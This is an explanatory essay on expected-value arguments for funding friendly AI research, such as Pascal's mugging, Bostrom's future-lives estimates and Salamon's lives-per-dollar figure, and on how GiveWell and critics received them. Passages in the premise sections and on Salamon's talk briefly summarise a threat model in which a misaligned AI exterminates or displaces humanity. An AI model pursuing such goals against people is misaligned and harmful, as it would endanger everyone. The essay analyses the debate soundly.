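# Pascal's-wager-style arguments for friendly AI research and how funders and grant reviewers have received them

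## The expected-value argument and its likeness to Pascal's wager

Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's name for a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals are compatible with human interests. The institute, a small American research charity, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and most people in the field now call the work AI alignment or AI safety. One argument for funding this work is that if advanced AI could end human civilisation, and an enormous number of people could live if civilisation survived, then even a very small chance of preventing the disaster may look worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that belief in God is the better bet because the possible reward is infinite. Many people who work on AI safety also dislike the argument,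 at least when it relies on tiny probabilities.

### Expected value and the wager

Both arguments use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a game that costs a dollar and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, with equal probability, so the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so someone who values money at its face value should play.

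Blaise Pascal applied the same method to religious belief. He thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and that people had to live one way or the other regardless. In the modern presentation the choice looks like this, where f1, f2 and f3 stand for any finite values:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and f1 the finite payoff of wagering for God if he does not. Wagering for God has an expected value of (∞ × p) + f1 × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value. So anyone who maximises expected value and gives God's existence a positive probability should wager for God, whether they put that probability at one in a trillion or one in two.

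The best-known reply is the "many gods" objection. Pascal's table includes only one God, but another might save only the followers of a different religion, or only atheists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* give two conditions that rival gods must meet to undermine the argument. They must also offer an infinite reward, since it would outweigh any finite one, and their requirements must conflict, so that nobody can satisfy them all. With such rivals, several rows of the table have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values no longer shows which to choose.

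Other objections concern infinity itself. A human being may be able to enjoy only a finite amount of good. Infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom, a common assumption in decision theory. If someone prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, the axiom implies that some gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to them. No such gamble exists if salvation has infinite utility, because any positive chance of it is worth more than any sum of money. Finally, someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has the same expected utility as a wholehearted believer, because half of infinity is still infinity.

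Another worry has less to do with infinity. One reason to maximise expected value is that the average result of many repeated gambles tends towards it. But Pascal's bettor plays only once, and the possible results are about as far apart as they could be.

### The argument for AI research, premise by premise

The argument for friendly AI research replaces the infinite reward in Pascal's wager with a very large finite one. Its first premise is that the future could hold an enormous number of lives. The standard figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates the potential lives lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom assumed 10^13 stars, enough material around each to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and 10^17 operations a second to simulate a human mind. These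 assumptions give 10^38 simulated people at any one time, or about that many lives per century, which is about 10^29 potential lives for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also counted only biological humans, at ten billion per star, and still got more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem at first to favour developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing anyone does now is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over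 ten million years.

The conclusion depends on counting possible people. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On that view, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would be very important but would not override every other concern. He added that if there is even a 1% chance that some existing people will live to enjoy a settled universe, the stakes for them may also be astronomical. But they would need the technology to arrive before they died, so speed would matter as well as safety.

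The second premise is that advanced AI could bring about the catastrophe. *Astronomical Waste* contains no argument for this, and the case comes from other work. The philosopher Derek Leben gives a short version in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). Following Bostrom's later writing, he reasons that an AI could have any of a vast range of goals, that these would very probably conflict with human ones, and that a sufficiently powerful system might find extermination the easiest way to end the conflict. The third premise is that research done now could make this less likely. On this argument, a very small reduction in the risk, multiplied by all those lives, exceeds what the same money would achieve in ordinary charity.

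Estimates of how many people could live in a supercluster support only the first of these premises. They are not evidence that AI is dangerous, much less that a particular research group knows what to do about it.

Bostrom made the comparison with lives saved explicit in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He started from an estimate that a mature civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, and gave that estimate a 1% chance of being correct. He wrote that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then have an expected value a hundred billion times that of a billion human lives, or 10^20 lives. Tarsney quotes this passage in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) as a practical example of the problems very small probabilities cause for decision theory.

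The multiplication gives a different result:

- 10^52 lives × 1% = 10^50 lives
- a billionth × a billionth × one percentage point = 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20
- 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom's stated figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. A reader asked about the discrepancy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Another reader checked the sum and agreed that the answer is 10^30. Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's conclusion. Still, it is odd that such a large error has no effect on the advice, which would also survive an equally large error in the other direction. Bostrom's allowance for doubt makes just as little difference, because a 1% chance of being right, though it sounds like a severe discount, only lowers the exponent from 52 to 50.

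### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and the leading advocate of friendly AI research, gave the finite form of the wager its name. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the 3 to the 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high. The stranger's number, which has one more arrow, is far larger.

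Yudkowsky worried that the mugger's threat, though absurdly improbable, was still not improbable enough to offset its stakes. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a short program can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and their product remains gigantic. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than hand over the money, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. His practical concern was AI design, because a machine built to follow the expected-value formula would lack the common sense to dismiss the threat.

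*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over if Pascal hands him his wallet. Pascal at first has a good defence, because the larger the promise, the less he believes it. He gives odds of one in a thousand on getting back ten times his money, and much worse odds on two thousand times. The mugger gets round this by asking for the odds before he names the reward. He claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising expected utility,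 gives up the wallet.

The order of the questions matters in funding appeals, as it does in Pascal's mugging. Once someone has agreed to a fixed "small but non-zero" probability, the other party can choose a payoff large enough to outweigh it. A donor can refuse to fix the probability before knowing the payoff, and insist that bigger claims need better evidence.

### What finite payoffs change

When Pascal says he has come to doubt the mathematics of infinity, Bostrom's mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite". A finite payoff avoids several objections to the wager. The argument no longer depends on making sense of infinite utility, and the continuity axiom holds. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe no longer does as well as the believer, because half of a large finite number is smaller than the whole. This last difference matters to grantmakers because,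 as Tarsney notes, expected-value reasoning treats two options as equal if each has some chance of the same infinite reward, even when one chance is far greater. With finite stakes, it ranks the more promising research project higher.

Making the payoff finite also weakens the argument, because the size of p, which Pascal could ignore, now matters. There is always some probability small enough to make the bet a bad one, so a critic can refute the argument by showing that the chance of success is below that point. With 10^50 lives at stake, however, the point is so low that this would be very hard to show.

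The many-gods objection still applies, in a changed form. If every reward is infinite, rival rewards tie whatever their probabilities. Finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and Yudkowsky pointed out that "whatever tiny differentials existed" would then settle the decision. Leben's article compares the possibility that AI destroys humanity with the possibility that humanity dies out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. He treats both losses as infinite, cancels them, and concludes that the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter in favour of building it. This argument works only if the losses are infinite. If extinction is a finite loss, and building AI carries a 5% risk of it while not building AI carries a 1% risk, the extra four percentage points of risk far outweigh the ordinary benefits.

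A donor to AI safety research has to consider that the research might backfire, for instance by helping someone build dangerous systems sooner. Other extinction risks, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, also threaten the same future, so a biosecurity charity can cite 10^50 lives as justifiably as an AI charity can. The donor therefore can't choose between them based on the size of the future, and still has to ask which one lowers its risk more per dollar.

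Another remaining problem is that the gamble happens only once. Most donors to a long shot will see no return, and extinction can't be repeated enough times for the results to approach the average. Tarsney reports a common intuition that taking such a gamble is permissible but not rationally required. Philosophers have since developed some theories based on that intuition and others that oppose it.

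Apart from the mathematics, the AI argument differs from Pascal's mugging because evidence can accumulate on whether AI is dangerous and whether a research programme is making progress, while the mugger offers only his word. How similar the two arguments are therefore depends on the probabilities, and people in this debate often mean different things by "the probability".

### Three probabilities and a $1 million grant

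Consider a grant of $1 million to an AI safety research group. Three separate probabilities bear on its value:

1. The baseline risk: how likely is the catastrophe if nobody makes the grant?
2. If the catastrophe is otherwise coming, how likely is it that this line of research, completed in time and put to use, would prevent it?
3. If it would, how likely is it that this one grant makes the difference between completing the research in time and failing to?

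Multiplied together, the three factors give the marginal probability, the amount by which the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe. People often misunderstand each other because they confuse these quantities. An advocate might say that the danger is nothing like a Pascalian long shot because its probability is 10%, and a critic might reply that a donor's chance of averting it is one in a billion. Both may be right, since the advocate is describing the baseline risk and the critic is describing the marginal probability.

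The following values are invented for illustration. If the baseline risk is 10%, the research has a 1 in 100 chance of working, and a $1 million grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, then the marginal probability is 1 in 10 million. The grant would save 800 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, the same money would save 200 lives there, a quarter as many.

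The next table varies one input at a time, and its last column replaces the 8 billion with the 10^50 lives in Bostrom's 2013 calculation.

| Invented assumptions | Marginal probability | Expected present lives saved | Expected lives saved, with future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10^43 |
| Baseline risk 50% | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | 5 × 10^43 |
| Baseline risk 1% | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 10^42 |
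| Grant matters with chance 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 10^41 |
| Grant matters with chance 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | 10^38 |

In the present-lives column, the verdict changes from row to row. A tenfold cut in any of the three probabilities cuts the answer tenfold, but some of them leave more room for disagreement than others. A baseline risk of 10% can be raised tenfold at most, while the chance that one grant makes the difference could plausibly be almost anything. The grant and the health charity come out even when that chance is 1 in 40,000.

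A funder can try to estimate this third probability. If the research needs $1 billion, money is the only constraint and every dollar helps equally, then a million dollars provides a thousandth of what is needed, and 1 in 1,000 is a fair first guess. If the main shortage is of capable researchers, or if another group would reach the same result a year later and still in time, the chance may be close to zero. Even a funder who is confident about the danger from AI therefore still has to ask about staff, track record and other sources of money.

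In the last column, the grant beats the health charity's 200 lives in every row because the number of future lives is so large. It would keep winning until the chance that it makes the difference fell to about 2 in 10^45. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10^20 from one of 1 in 10^40 by reading a grant proposal, so hopeless proposals pass along with excellent ones.

The two columns leave a wide range of values between them. In the fourth row, where the marginal probability is one in a billion, the grant saves only 8 present lives in expectation. It would match the health charity if 200 billion lives were at stake, about 25 times the present population. A person could accept that figure by supposing that humanity lasts a few thousand more years on Earth, with no superclusters and no simulated minds. At that probability, a fairly modest concern for future generations is enough for the grant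 to match the charity. An advocate who needs 10^50 lives to justify the grant concedes that the probability is extraordinarily small.

Two corrections to the last column make the result depend more on the probabilities. First, the grant could do harm. If it has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a slightly larger chance, 1.1 in 10 million, of causing it, it loses 80 present lives in expectation, or 10^42 lives with the future included. Counting future lives makes the estimate larger without changing its sign, and estimates this fine can easily have the wrong sign. Second, the health charity's figure of 200 leaves out any effect on the far future. Healthier and richer societies might handle dangerous technology a little better. If $1 million spent on health lowers the risk of extinction by even one part in a trillion, another invented number, it saves 10^38 lives in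 expectation. The choice between the two then depends on comparing one in 10 million with one in a trillion, because both are multiplied by the same 10^50.

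## The Singularity Institute's appeal to donors, 2007–2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. The institute turned to the risks of AI in 2005, according to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It stayed small for years. Its staff told GiveWell (2011), an American charity evaluator, that it spent about $500,000 a year in total. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon earned $36,000.

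The Singularity Institute relied on gifts from individuals. In the summer of 2011 it asked its supporters for $125,000, which a group of named backers had promised to match (Singularity Institute 2011). The appeal quoted Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the institute's best-known donor, who called it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy" because a small amount of money could make a big difference. According to one supporter, Thiel had at one point given more than all other donors combined.

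Yudkowsky thought most donors would need some teaching before they gave. He complained that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete with an imaginary Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens unless the audience understood marginal expected utility and scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a million victims than about a thousand. He spent several years writing essays on these basics and said the institute grew faster as a result. Many of its supporters were therefore already used to multiplying probabilities by lives when they decided where to give.

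### Salamon's calculation

Salamon gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. In the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that almost any goals would be better served by putting the matter in human bodies and their surroundings to some other use. She thought people could still prevent this, because AI designers would need to understand only the one mind they chose to build, just as a bridge builder doesn't need to predict how every possible bridge behaves.

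The closing talk put numbers on the argument. Salamon multiplied four probabilities:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| Humanity manages to develop safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is the reason it manages | 30% | 7.7% |

Her slide gave the result as 7%. With roughly 7 billion people then alive, that is 490 million expected lives, which she treated as a lower bound because it left out future generations.

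Salamon's 7% was her estimate of the chance that work already under way would prevent the world from ending. The New Atlantis (2009), an American magazine whose reporter covered the summit live and found such estimates a little absurd, mistook it for the chance that the world would end. She put that chance at 64% if nobody developed safeguards, and at 38% after allowing for the possibility that somebody would.

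She then divided the lives by the effort needed to save them. In the comments on the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal, a reader quoted a transcript in which she said "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives", which confirms the figure of eight lives per dollar often attributed to her. She also estimated 800 lives saved for half a day of someone's time.

If Salamon divided the 490 million directly, eight lives per dollar implies a total cost of about $60 million, or some 120 years of the institute's spending. So in the talk she seems to have been valuing a much larger effort than the institute's own. In 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic, published the figure as Salamon's claim about donations to MIRI, and defenders objected that she had been talking about work on AI risk in general. That was a reasonable objection about the talk, but Salamon had also applied the number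 to the institute in writing. Soon after the summit, a donor with $1,000 asked why it should go to the institute and not to the SENS Foundation, which funds research on ageing. She replied that the institute reduced existential risk at a rate she would "very crudely ballpark" at eight current lives per dollar.

In the same reply, Salamon said that a thousand dollars would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's time, to be spent on academic papers or on persuading talented and influential people to take the risk seriously. So she was estimating that this month of work would save 8,000 people in expectation. She could point to papers and conference talks that earlier donations had funded, but whether these lowered the risk of extinction, and by how much, was a guess.

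Some readers were impressed, and one worked out that $150 would save as many people as Oskar Schindler had. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the 2011 appeal, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and said he would donate to the institute if the claim was true. Another commenter thought a rough calculation with such an extraordinary result was probably wrong.

### Small probabilities or unsupported ones

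If a dollar saves an expected eight lives out of 7 billion, it has about a one in 900 million chance of preventing extinction. Doubling the institute's $500,000 budget for a year would then have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction. One participant in the online debate said this probability didn't sound obviously crazy, but was higher than they would assign to an organisation just because it claimed to reduce the risk.

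Yudkowsky set a stricter standard in a later exchange about the video. Before watching it, he promised to disown the argument on MIRI's behalf if it gave friendly AI no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He said he didn't take on long-term projects at such odds. When he reached the slide with the 7% figure, he concluded that the argument wasn't a Pascal's wager, reasoning that sane people start internet companies on a 7% chance of a large payoff. But an 80% chance that anyone ever builds advanced AI seemed too low to him, and he suspected that both of the 80% figures were chosen partly because they sounded reasonable. He also thought the last factor, 30%, was arguably too low, because any later success would probably be due in part to the institute's early work.

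His opponent in the exchange replied that it wasn't enough for humanity's survival to owe something to the institute. The calculation could guide a donor only if humanity would survive if the institute got the money and die out if it didn't. The opponent doubted that any donor could be 30% sure of having picked an organisation whose funding was that decisive, and observed that even Thiel gave the institute only a small fraction of his income.

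The opponent was right about what the factor has to mean, but correcting it is not enough to overturn the calculation. Changing the factor from 30% to 0.3% lowers the result to 0.08 lives per dollar, or $12.50 a life. In 2009, GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, a health charity, would save lives for under $1,000 each. Salamon's estimate would match that only if the last factor fell to about 1 in 27,000. But nobody in the debate had evidence to show whether the factor was closer to 30% or to 1 in 27,000.

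Another supporter made the estimate differently, assuming a 10% risk from AI and supposing that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who didn't yet take safety seriously. Multiplying 10% by 30% and dividing by $10 million gives a risk reduction of three in a billion per dollar. The supporter put this at a little over two lives per dollar and immediately distrusted so large a number. The correct figure is 21 lives, since three in a billion is multiplied by 7 billion people. The result is close to Salamon's, but that is weak support for either estimate, because both multiply guesses and the second also assumes that persuading researchers removes the danger.

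Critics distrusted such results because opportunities to save several lives for a dollar must be very rare, while mistakes in rough calculations are common. They argued that when a calculation points to such an opportunity, a mistake is the more likely explanation, and it would take a lot of evidence to show otherwise.

Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also said that she had discussed it with many people and that the bargain seemed robust. She said a slower arrival of AI would lower the estimate by perhaps a factor of ten. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said he definitely disagreed that the bargain seemed robust. Published estimates of the cost of saving a life through ordinary charity had risen from $200 to about $1,600 within a few years, even though that cost was much easier to measure. Salamon agreed with him, saying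 that the question looked more complicated than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation achieved was lower though still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

### Appeals to a minuscule chance

Some supporters thought the argument didn't need probabilities as large as Salamon's, because even an infinitesimal chance of saving humanity would justify a gift. In one version, $500 raises the institute's chance of success by one in 7 billion. In expectation, that saves one person now alive, the same as giving to a charity that can save a life for $500. Counting future generations then favors the gift to AI research. On Salamon's figures, $500 would raise the chance of success by about 4,000 times as much.

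A utilitarian donor who was leaning towards the institute made the same argument without the arithmetic. The donor granted that friendly AI might never amount to anything and that the institute might have minuscule influence on it, but held that the enormous consequences of success outweighed both doubts.

One critic replied that this argument was Pascal's wager with finite numbers. The institute might make matters worse, just as worshipping the wrong god might send the worshipper to hell, and at odds of one in 7 billion nobody could say whether the helpful or the harmful effect was larger. The critic compared the argument to concentrating on "heads" while tossing a coin. Because thoughts are physical processes, concentrating presumably has some tiny effect on the coin, but there is no reason to think it favours heads.

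Defenders answered that trying to do something usually makes it more likely, just as someone who sets out for a grocery store is more likely to arrive there than at a random address. A sceptic pointed out that nobody had ever seen this store, and that some others looking for it thought the institute was going the wrong way. Another defender gave a numerical example in which the institute had a two-in-a-million chance of helping and a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm, leaving a net one-in-a-million chance in its favour.

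Subtracting the chance of harm from the chance of help is correct, but it assumes that somebody can estimate both chances, which the critic denied. A research group's results and influence on other researchers may show whether it helps more than it harms, but they can't show whether a $500 gift shifts the odds by one in 7 billion in the right direction.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of director of research at the institute, disputed the premise about AI's danger. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he agreed that advanced AI carried risks but rejected the much stronger claim that building it without a proof of friendliness would very probably end the human race.

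Goertzel complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for this claim, so he constructed one. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably undergo a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise to abilities far beyond human ones. The resulting system would probably resemble most possible minds, which don't share human values closely enough to keep people alive and happy. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he didn't accept them. He objected that engineers would not be picking a mind at random from all possible minds. He also wrote that showing a frightening outcome was possible was very different from showing that it was likely.

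The usual reply was that expected value counts unlikely outcomes too. One commenter argued that a 1% chance of extinction would be worth acting on because things with a 1% chance happen quite often, whereas nobody should expect a mugger with magic powers. The commenter added that it would be wrong to assume everything goes well in the other 99%, which may include other outcomes with a probability of around 1% that also need counting. This point helps Goertzel, who worried more about one such outcome, malicious people using early AI systems for destruction.

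The reply is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a disaster merely because it is unlikely, but it doesn't address how likely the disaster is, which Goertzel was disputing. Changing Salamon's second factor from 80% to 1% cuts her result from eight lives per dollar to a tenth of a life per dollar. That would still be remarkably good value if her other figures were right, so a donor could agree with Goertzel and still fund the research. Holding back advanced AI until someone can prove it friendly is harder to defend, because at 1%, people who care mainly about those alive today would have to weigh the danger against decades without the technology's benefits.

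### Yudkowsky's case against tiny probabilities

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote that many readers of the institute's supporters' forum found arguments of the Pascal's mugging type sufficient. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term for reasoning he thought was mistaken, asked who these people were. The utilitarian donor's argument suggests that such people existed, but Yudkowsky's own writings from the period reject this reasoning.

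In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), published some months before Salamon's talk, Yudkowsky complained that people shout "Pascal's wager" whenever they hear of a large payoff. His main example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. A supporter says it might give someone a thousand more years of life, and a listener objects that this is Pascal's wager. According to Yudkowsky, the listener reasons that such a large payoff would justify the bet even at a tiny probability, then assumes the probability must be tiny and stops thinking. But Pascal's argument fails because his God is very improbable and has equally likely rivals. A large payoff shows neither that an outcome is improbable nor that an opposite outcome cancels it.

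Issawiki's later article *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* treats the contrast between a 1% chance and the mugger's threat as the standard defence of AI safety work. This defence needs an argument that AI safety work has something like a 1% chance of reducing the risk. Yudkowsky's essay can't provide that argument, since its point is that the probability can't be inferred from the size of the payoff.

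Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013) recounts a story from 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi called this a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

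Yudkowsky took the story to show that Fermi should never have said ten per cent, rather than as a lesson in multiplying a small probability by a large harm. He thought that nothing then known in physics made a chain reaction unlikely, and that Fermi may have chosen a number because it sounded suitably sceptical. Yudkowsky suspected that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand. This is a fair warning about made-up probabilities, though one example can't show that scientists usually make them too low. People remember Szilard because the chain reaction worked, and they have forgotten many other remote possibilities that came to nothing.

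Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later a major donor to work on AI risk, reasoned much as Rabi had. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease. His argument did not depend on astronomical numbers of future people, but his figure was only for the baseline risk.

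Yudkowsky had two reasons for telling advocates to avoid tiny probabilities. He believed that some ways of reducing existential risk had at least a moderate chance of success, and that these would always be a better use of money than a long shot with the same payoff. He also thought it was bad manners to argue that the probability could be as small as you like, because this made the conclusion immune to facts. He wrote that anyone who tried to plan their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff was almost certainly doomed in practice.

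This rule applied to whole projects. Yudkowsky didn't consider it Pascalian to fund a large effort with a serious chance of success, even though each dollar would add only a tiny amount to that chance. It would be Pascalian if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny chance and someone used the size of the payoff to cut off discussion of alternatives. He could therefore accept Salamon's 7% and reject 1 in 2,000, even though a year's share of the 7% might come to about 1 in 2,000. He also called it a misguided attempt at modesty to say that friendly AI probably mattered a great deal but that MIRI had only a tiny chance of being instrumental in it. But a donor choosing between MIRI and another group still has to estimate MIRI's chance of being instrumental, and that estimate doesn't follow from the project as a whole having a good chance.

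The mugger himself remained a problem, and *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) considers a way to refuse him. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested penalizing claims of enormous influence. If one person's decision determines the fate of N people, only a tiny share of people can be in that position, so the prior probability that you are that person should be about one in N. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and would apply it in addition to the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses.

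The penalty cancels the mugger's huge number. Suppose he promises to save N lives and his story starts with a probability of c/N, where c is the penalty for complexity. He then produces evidence that makes the story L times as likely. As long as the probability remains small, it is now about cL/N, so the expected number of lives saved is N × cL/N, or cL, which does not depend on N. If c is one in a thousand and L is a million, both invented for illustration, the expected benefit is a thousand lives, whether the mugger promised to save a trillion people or 3↑↑↑↑3. Naming a larger number no longer helps him, so he has to show better evidence.

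If the mugger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette of him appears in the sky, the evidence may now be strong enough to make paying him five dollars worthwhile. But with N as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, the probability that he is honest is still practically zero, so the person who pays must remain almost certain that the whole thing is a fraud. Yudkowsky disliked this consequence and found it a strange state of mind, but he couldn't think of a better rule.

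The same penalty applies to friendly AI, because if 10^50 people could live in the future, anyone who can affect whether they will exist has extraordinary leverage. Yudkowsky didn't want a rule that would force people to reject good physical evidence for such a future just because the number was large. Hanson's version lets evidence raise the probability, but it removes the easiest way to strengthen an appeal for funds, which is to raise the estimate of future lives. Raising it from 10^50 to 10^60 also makes the required leverage 10^10 times less probable, so the expected value of the donation doesn't change.

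## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute, 2011–2014

GiveWell investigates charities for donors and publishes a short list of those it thinks do the most good per dollar. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, described many of its followers as finance or software professionals with two hours a year to decide where to give. GiveWell suggested charities to them such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. But readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. At first GiveWell could answer that it covered only certain fields, such as international aid, but this was no longer true once it started GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving.

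Some people told Karnofsky that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. He answered this general argument in 2011 and wrote about the institute itself in 2012.

### The Bayesian adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky objected to donors multiplying several rough guesses together and treating the product as the value of a donation. This method treats a wild guess the same as a well-tested estimate. By its logic, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess that spending $1,000 on medical research might save two lives.

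He thought restaurant reviews showed the mistake most clearly. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under the same rule, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

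Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error in an estimate instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. It starts from a prior, which is what a person would expect of a charity before seeing any estimate of its value. Let the prior be a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σp. Zero stands for an average charity, not a useless one. An estimate E then arrives, and its errors also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σe. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two:

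adjusted value = E × σp² / (σp² + σe²)

The fraction is the share of the estimate that remains after the adjustment. In Karnofsky's example, E is 10 and σp is 1, so someone is claiming a charity is ten standard deviations better than average.

| Error in the estimate (σe) | Share that survives | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

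A precise estimate of a charity's impact needs little adjustment. But when the error is as large as the estimate, a charity that looked spectacular ends up rated barely above average, because it is much more likely that the estimate is wrong than that the charity is that good.

Karnofsky applied the same formula to Pascal's mugging. If the error always equals the estimate, the adjusted value is E/(E² + 1), or just under 1/E, so a claim worth a million units has an adjusted value of about a millionth of a unit. Someone who tried to be cautious by giving the claim only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right would still value it at 100 units, so even a 99.99% discount is far too small in this model. When the mugger names a bigger number, Karnofsky's adjustment lowers the expected value, whereas Yudkowsky's leverage penalty leaves it unchanged. Karnofsky found the lower value natural, and said he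 would worry more about a mugger who threatened one person than about one who threatened 3↑↑↑3.

This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claimed value. Karnofsky defended that assumption in a second 2011 post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation has about the same chance of being completely wrong whether it comes out at 5 or at 500. In the model, there is always a 16% chance that the charity is really average or worse. A single such estimate can raise the adjusted value to at most 0.5, when E is 1.

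Several independent estimates can support a higher adjusted value than one can. If K such estimates are equally rough and give the same answer, the adjusted value can be at most √K/2, which is 1 for four estimates and 5 for a hundred. Karnofsky took this as support for GiveWell's existing practice of examining a charity from as many angles as possible and looking for places where the case for it might fail. Repeating a calculation with the same data and assumptions would not count as a new angle.

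A reader objected that such a wide symmetrical error implies that the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be catastrophically bad. Karnofsky replied that the problem disappears if the bell curve describes the logarithm of a charity's impact. He also admitted that he trusted his intuitions more than the model, and that people usually couldn't say what the right prior was. The formula therefore explains why a donor might distrust a shaky estimate, but a donor can't use it to work out how much to distrust the institute's.

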